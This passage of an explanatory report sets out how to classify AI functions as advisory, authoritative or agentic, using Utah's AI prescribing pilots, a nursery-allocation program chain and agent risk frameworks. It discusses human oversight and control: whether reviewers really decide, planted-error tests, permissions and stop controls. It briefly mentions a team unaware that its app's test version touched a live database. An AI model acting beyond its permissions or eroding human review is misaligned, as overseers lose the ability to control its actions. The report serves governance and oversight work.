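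Even if every company makes this calculation correctly, the combined effect may be one that nobody chose. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with its researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, warns that thousands or millions of reasonable delegations could leave no human really deciding anything. People would never see the options that AI had left out. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks each system handles. After five years of letting the software send the van, the florist may have nobody left who knows about the locked gate.

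## A procedure for classifying a system

The florist won't notice that its software has gone from suggesting routes to running deliveries unless someone recorded how it first worked and checks again later. No law or standard sets out how to do this for all three roles. The seven steps below draw on the legal tests, experiments and failures described so far, and nobody has yet tried the whole sequence on real systems.

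| Step | Question | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the functions | What does the product do, including with cases it rejects or never shows to anyone? | Product documents, staff interviews |
| 2. Trace each path to effect | Which programs and people come between the output and its consequence? | Logs of real cases, staff interviews |
| 3. Look for people it binds | If nobody intervenes, does the output settle what someone else gets, owes or may do? | Contracts, statutes, letters to the people affected |
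| 4. Look for what it can commit | Can it spend money, send messages or change records without approval? | Permissions, such as credentials and spending limits |
| 5. Check the reviewers | Does a person really decide before the effect occurs? | Planted errors, override data, time per case, interviews |
| 6. Rate reversibility and scale | How many people could one fault reach before someone notices, and who can undo it? | Volume logs, past incidents, a trial recovery |
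| 7. Record the result | What is the role, who is responsible, and which events require a new assessment? | A dated record with a named owner |

A function is advisory if a person who can judge and reject its output actually decides before anything happens. Otherwise, it is authoritative if it binds someone else and agentic if it can commit resources without approval, and it is often both.

The list of functions should include any filtering the software does. If a recruitment tool shows the recruiter only 100 of 1,000 applicants, hiding the other 900 is a separate function with its own path to effect.

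An assessor can trace a path most easily by working backwards, picking ten recent refusals or payments and finding out what happened immediately before each, then before that. Interviews alone are not enough, because staff may not know how the software works. Jason Lemkin's team, for example, did not realise that the test version of their app used the live database. But interviews can reveal things missing from the logs, such as a manager's order to always follow the score.

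To find out which actions a system can carry out, the assessor should check its permissions and ignore its instructions. A good test is to log in to a copy of the system with the software's own credentials and try actions the software is not supposed to take.

### Whether the reviewers decide

Utah has drafted an unusually specific description of reviews that do not count. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft state law on medical AI, posted on 24 November 2026, requires a licensed clinician to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five arrangements:

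- The clinician checks only a sample of the outputs.
- The clinician checks after the output has reached the patient.
- The clinician confirms only that the system ran or that a form is complete.
- The output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it.
- The clinician is overloaded, rushed or too poorly informed to judge each output properly.

The list would work just as well for loans or benefits. An assessor can identify most of these arrangements from the design of the workflow, but finding an overloaded reviewer takes measurement. Time stamps may show that someone worked too fast to have read anything, but planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them gives better evidence. The assessor should also ask reviewers privately what happens to them when they disagree with the software.

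### What to write down

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026), a guide for computer security teams, uses a table with one row for each workflow. The row lists the AI's level of autonomy for each kind of action, such as reading or deleting. It also lists the person accountable for the AI, the point at which someone can approve or reverse an action, and the harm that remains possible. Each row also includes the events that reopen the decision and an expiry date.

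Utah's draft would require similar records from hospitals. Nonalgorithmic reports that a hospital would have to state in writing, for every AI tool, which version is running, which patients it is used on, and who must review or overrule its output.

An organisation should reassess a system when it gets a new permission, a new use or an updated model. It should also reassess after changes that don't alter the software, such as doubling the reviewer's workload or letting drafts go out automatically at 5 p.m. Each assessment should have an expiry date, because the organisation may not notice smaller changes.

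### Safeguards for each role

| Role | What tends to go wrong | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The person follows a wrong answer or overlooks what the software left out | Accuracy tests on the deployer's own cases, evidence that is quick to check, a screen that shows every option |
| Authoritative | The person affected cannot find out about a mistake or get it corrected | Notice, reasons for the particular decision, an appeal to someone with the file and the power to change the result, no enforcement in the meantime |
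| Agentic | The system acts before anyone notices | Narrow permissions, hard limits on amounts and repetitions, a stop control that works whatever the model does, backups |

A function with two roles needs the safeguards for both, because safeguards for one role may do little for another. A stop button would not have helped Teddy Broe learn that Michigan's unemployment agency had accused him of fraud. Even with a perfect explanation of every order its software sent, Knight Capital could still have lost most of the money in the time it took someone to read it.

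Accuracy helps in every role, but it does not remove the need for appeals, because a system that decides 10,000 claims with 99% accuracy still gets 100 of them wrong.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah allowed the company Nolla Health to test software that diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the state's licensing division also signed, relaxes some state rules for twelve months and covers only the services described in the company's proposal.

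Physicians check less as the pilot progresses. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives somewhat different terms, perhaps because it describes the state's oversight model in general.

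| Stage | Bruce's account | The state's FAQ | Role when prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription | Advisory, if they really decide |
| Later review | A physician reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review decisions weekly, afterwards | Authoritative and agentic |
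| Sampling | A physician checks a weekly sample | Monthly audits cover at least 10% of cases, and someone reviews every reported adverse event | Authoritative and agentic |

Suppose the 100th and 101st patients have the same acne and give the same answers, and the system proposes tretinoin, a common acne cream, for both. A physician must approve the 100th patient's prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. If the state has let the company advance, the 101st patient's prescription goes straight to the pharmacy, and a physician may read it days later, when the patient is already using the cream.

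The same software handles both patients, but its role has changed. It is now authoritative because no physician decides whether this patient may have the medicine, and agentic because it sends the order itself. A pharmacist may still question the prescription but does not normally diagnose the acne. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name at all three stages, so the name does not indicate whether a physician or the software made the decision.

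The software's second function is to turn patients away. It blocks anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne, or passes them to a physician. The approving physicians check prescriptions, so if the software misreads a date of birth and blocks an adult, perhaps nobody will review the refusal. This function could therefore be authoritative from the first day. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time, so those who suspect a mistake have a way to appeal.

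#### The evidence for reducing review

According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, the software can leave the approval stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", the conditions that should block a prescription. The company must then apply to advance.

Automation bias raises the agreement rate, so physicians who approved every proposal without reading it would produce 100% agreement and help the software qualify for less supervision. The rate would be much more informative if physicians diagnosed each patient before seeing the software's proposal. Outside auditors also review decision logs and test the software's guardrails, which may reveal errors that physicians approved.

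A system that makes no errors over a few hundred patients may still make rare ones. If *n* independent cases contain no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 cases without a missed hard stop, the rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, or 100 patients in every 10,000.

The audits in the sampling stage have a similar limit. Suppose the software writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, of which 10 are wrong. A random audit of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one wrong prescription, but on average nine of the 10 go unchecked.

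These odds may well be acceptable for acne creams, which a patient can stop using. The state has excluded oral medicines and controlled substances from the pilot, and says it requires more evidence when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo.

The system's role can also change back, even if nobody alters the software. A severe adverse event or critical failure must be reported to the state within 24 hours and returns the pilot to full physician review, which makes prescribing advisory again.

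#### What the classification would change

Under the draft law, reviewing prescriptions afterwards or checking a sample would not count as meaningful review. Nolla's later stages would therefore fall outside the "assistive" class, in which a clinician decides before the software acts, and into either the "directive" or the "integrated autonomous" class. Systems in those two classes may operate only under a special agreement with the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients could also sue whoever controls such a system for malpractice, as they could sue a doctor.

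A dispute over an earlier pilot was also about what physicians would still decide. Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions, and the company's agreement with Utah allows the software to eventually send renewals to pharmacies without a physician's approval. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill requires clinical reassessment. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board's call to suspend the pilot and asked for physician oversight that was "substantive, not symbolic". *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported in November that a practitioner was still authorising every request.

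Utah has since tightened the conditions for Doctronic to move to lighter review. Originally, the company could qualify after 250 prescriptions in total, so 240 for blood pressure and 10 for asthma could have moved both groups of medicines to lighter review. Now each group needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the state's approval. This is a good reason to classify functions separately, since success with one group is weak evidence of success with another.

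### One ranks, one decides, one executes

A city has 40 subsidised nursery places and 100 applicant families. A ranking program puts the families in order of need. A decision program offers places to the top 40 and refuses the others. A messaging program then emails the families and removes those refused from the waiting list.

| Program | Considered alone | In the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Appears advisory, because it only produces a list | Determines who gets a place |
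| Decision | Authoritative, but sends nothing | Applies the cut-off to a ranking that nobody has checked |
| Messaging | Agentic, but does not choose whom to refuse | Makes the refusal take effect |

Suppose the ranking program mistakes a family's monthly income of $2,000 for its weekly income and places the family 70th instead of 10th. The other two programs work correctly, and the family loses its place. The ranking supplier can say it only makes lists, the decision supplier can say it only applies the city's cut-off, and the messaging supplier can say it only sends emails.

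No single program produces the refusal, so the city has to classify the whole chain, which is both authoritative and agentic. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI similarly treat linked programs as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

Classifying the programs separately would also lead to poor safeguards. The city might let families appeal the decision program's refusals, but an official who checked only that program would find that it had correctly refused the family ranked 70th. The official needs the income figure that the ranking program used to discover the mistake, so the city should keep that figure with the case until the end and let the appeals official correct the ranking.

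Testing each program separately can hide how often the chain fails. If each of the three programs handles 95% of cases correctly, their errors are independent, and any error makes the final result wrong, then the chain is right in only about 86% of cases (0.95³).

A person can divide the chain only by making an independent decision. If an official with every family's file reviewed all 100 results before the emails went out, the ranking and decision programs would be advisory. If she reviewed only the 40 offers, the programs would still be authoritative for the 60 refusals. An assessor can therefore find where a chain starts by working backwards from the effect to the last person who made an independent decision.

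### Sorting agents by risk

Many organisations want a risk rating as well as a role. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and the scale of possible harm. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or if its user only observes, which is the highest of the five user-role levels. It is low-risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension.

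Liu and colleagues use the highest score so that averaging can't hide one serious danger. They also calculate an average, meant to separate medium from low risk, but under their published rules it never does, because an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score above 1, which already rules out the low tier.

ARC would probably rate Nolla's software as high-risk at every stage, because it handles regulated health data and serves the public. That warning is reasonable, but only the autonomy score would change when physicians stopped approving prescriptions in advance.

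None of the twelve dimensions directly covers whether an output binds someone outside the organisation. Credit decisions appear on a separate checklist, which affects the recommended controls but not the tier. A company that relied on the tier alone could install monitoring and a kill switch without noticing that the people it refused credit needed reasons and a way to appeal.

Liu and colleagues give a chain of agents the highest tier of any agent in it. This rule is simple, and it prevents a dangerous agent from being overlooked among harmless ones. It works less well when the danger comes from how the agents are connected. A chain of three medium-risk agents would be rated medium-risk, even if an error that staff could correct at the first agent became permanent by the third. An assessor could avoid this by scoring the chain as if it were one agent.

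ARC covers dangers that the three roles leave out, such as how long an agent keeps data and how that data could leak. An organisation could use the role to choose the kind of safeguard and the tier to decide how strict it should be.

### Fixed categories or continuous tracking

Any classification can later become wrong. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed categories are increasingly inadequate on their own. The same language model may summarise an article and then support a clinical decision. A system may change as its data change without crossing a formal boundary. When several agents negotiate, authority depends on the relations between them. A hospital may install a tool to give advice, but its clinicians may come to trust it so much that they rarely override it.

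Engin and Hand propose tracking three dimensions continuously. *Decision authority* is who decides, *process autonomy* is how far the system runs without people, and *accountability* is how responsibility is divided among those involved. They would also monitor thresholds, such as the point at which people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. The Utah pilot includes such a threshold.

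Part of their criticism does not apply to a procedure that classifies functions. A hospital that uses the same model sometimes for summaries and sometimes for diagnoses makes two entries in its record. The nursery chain gets a single classification that covers the relations between its programs.

Gradual change is a more serious problem. It is usually clear when software becomes agentic, because a credential either lets it make payments or does not. But advice can become authoritative gradually. For example, a reviewer might catch 60% of planted errors in January, 45% in June and 10% in December, while her job description and the interface she uses stay the same.

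A patient needs to know whether she has a right to a review, and a court has to rule on whether she had one. Before signing a contract for software, a hospital must settle who will handle appeals and who will carry the insurance. They could not answer these questions from a decision authority score of 0.6 unless people had already agreed what follows from that score.

Engin and Hand accept this. They want categories to rest on measured dimensions, just as doctors define "overweight" and "obese" by cut-offs on the body mass index, and they warn that changing rules too often creates confusion. They therefore object to a fixed procedure mainly over how often to measure and who may move the cut-offs. They also concede that there is no standard way to measure the three dimensions.

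One of the measures they suggest, the rate at which clinicians override a tool, could mislead because it also falls when the software improves. A hospital that tracked only overrides might conclude after a good update that its clinicians had stopped deciding.

Planted errors avoid this problem, and a contract can tie consequences to the results. A hospital could test its reviewers with 50 planted errors every three months and agree to treat the tool as authoritative if they catch fewer than 40%. With only 50 errors, reviewers whose true catch rate is 50% could easily score anywhere from 36% to 64%. The hospital could therefore require a score above 60% before it calls the tool advisory again, so that the label doesn't change back and forth by chance.

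The hospital would have to choose these numbers based on how a missed error could harm a patient. It would also have to accept that reviewers may stop paying attention the day after a test, in which case the label would be wrong for almost three months.
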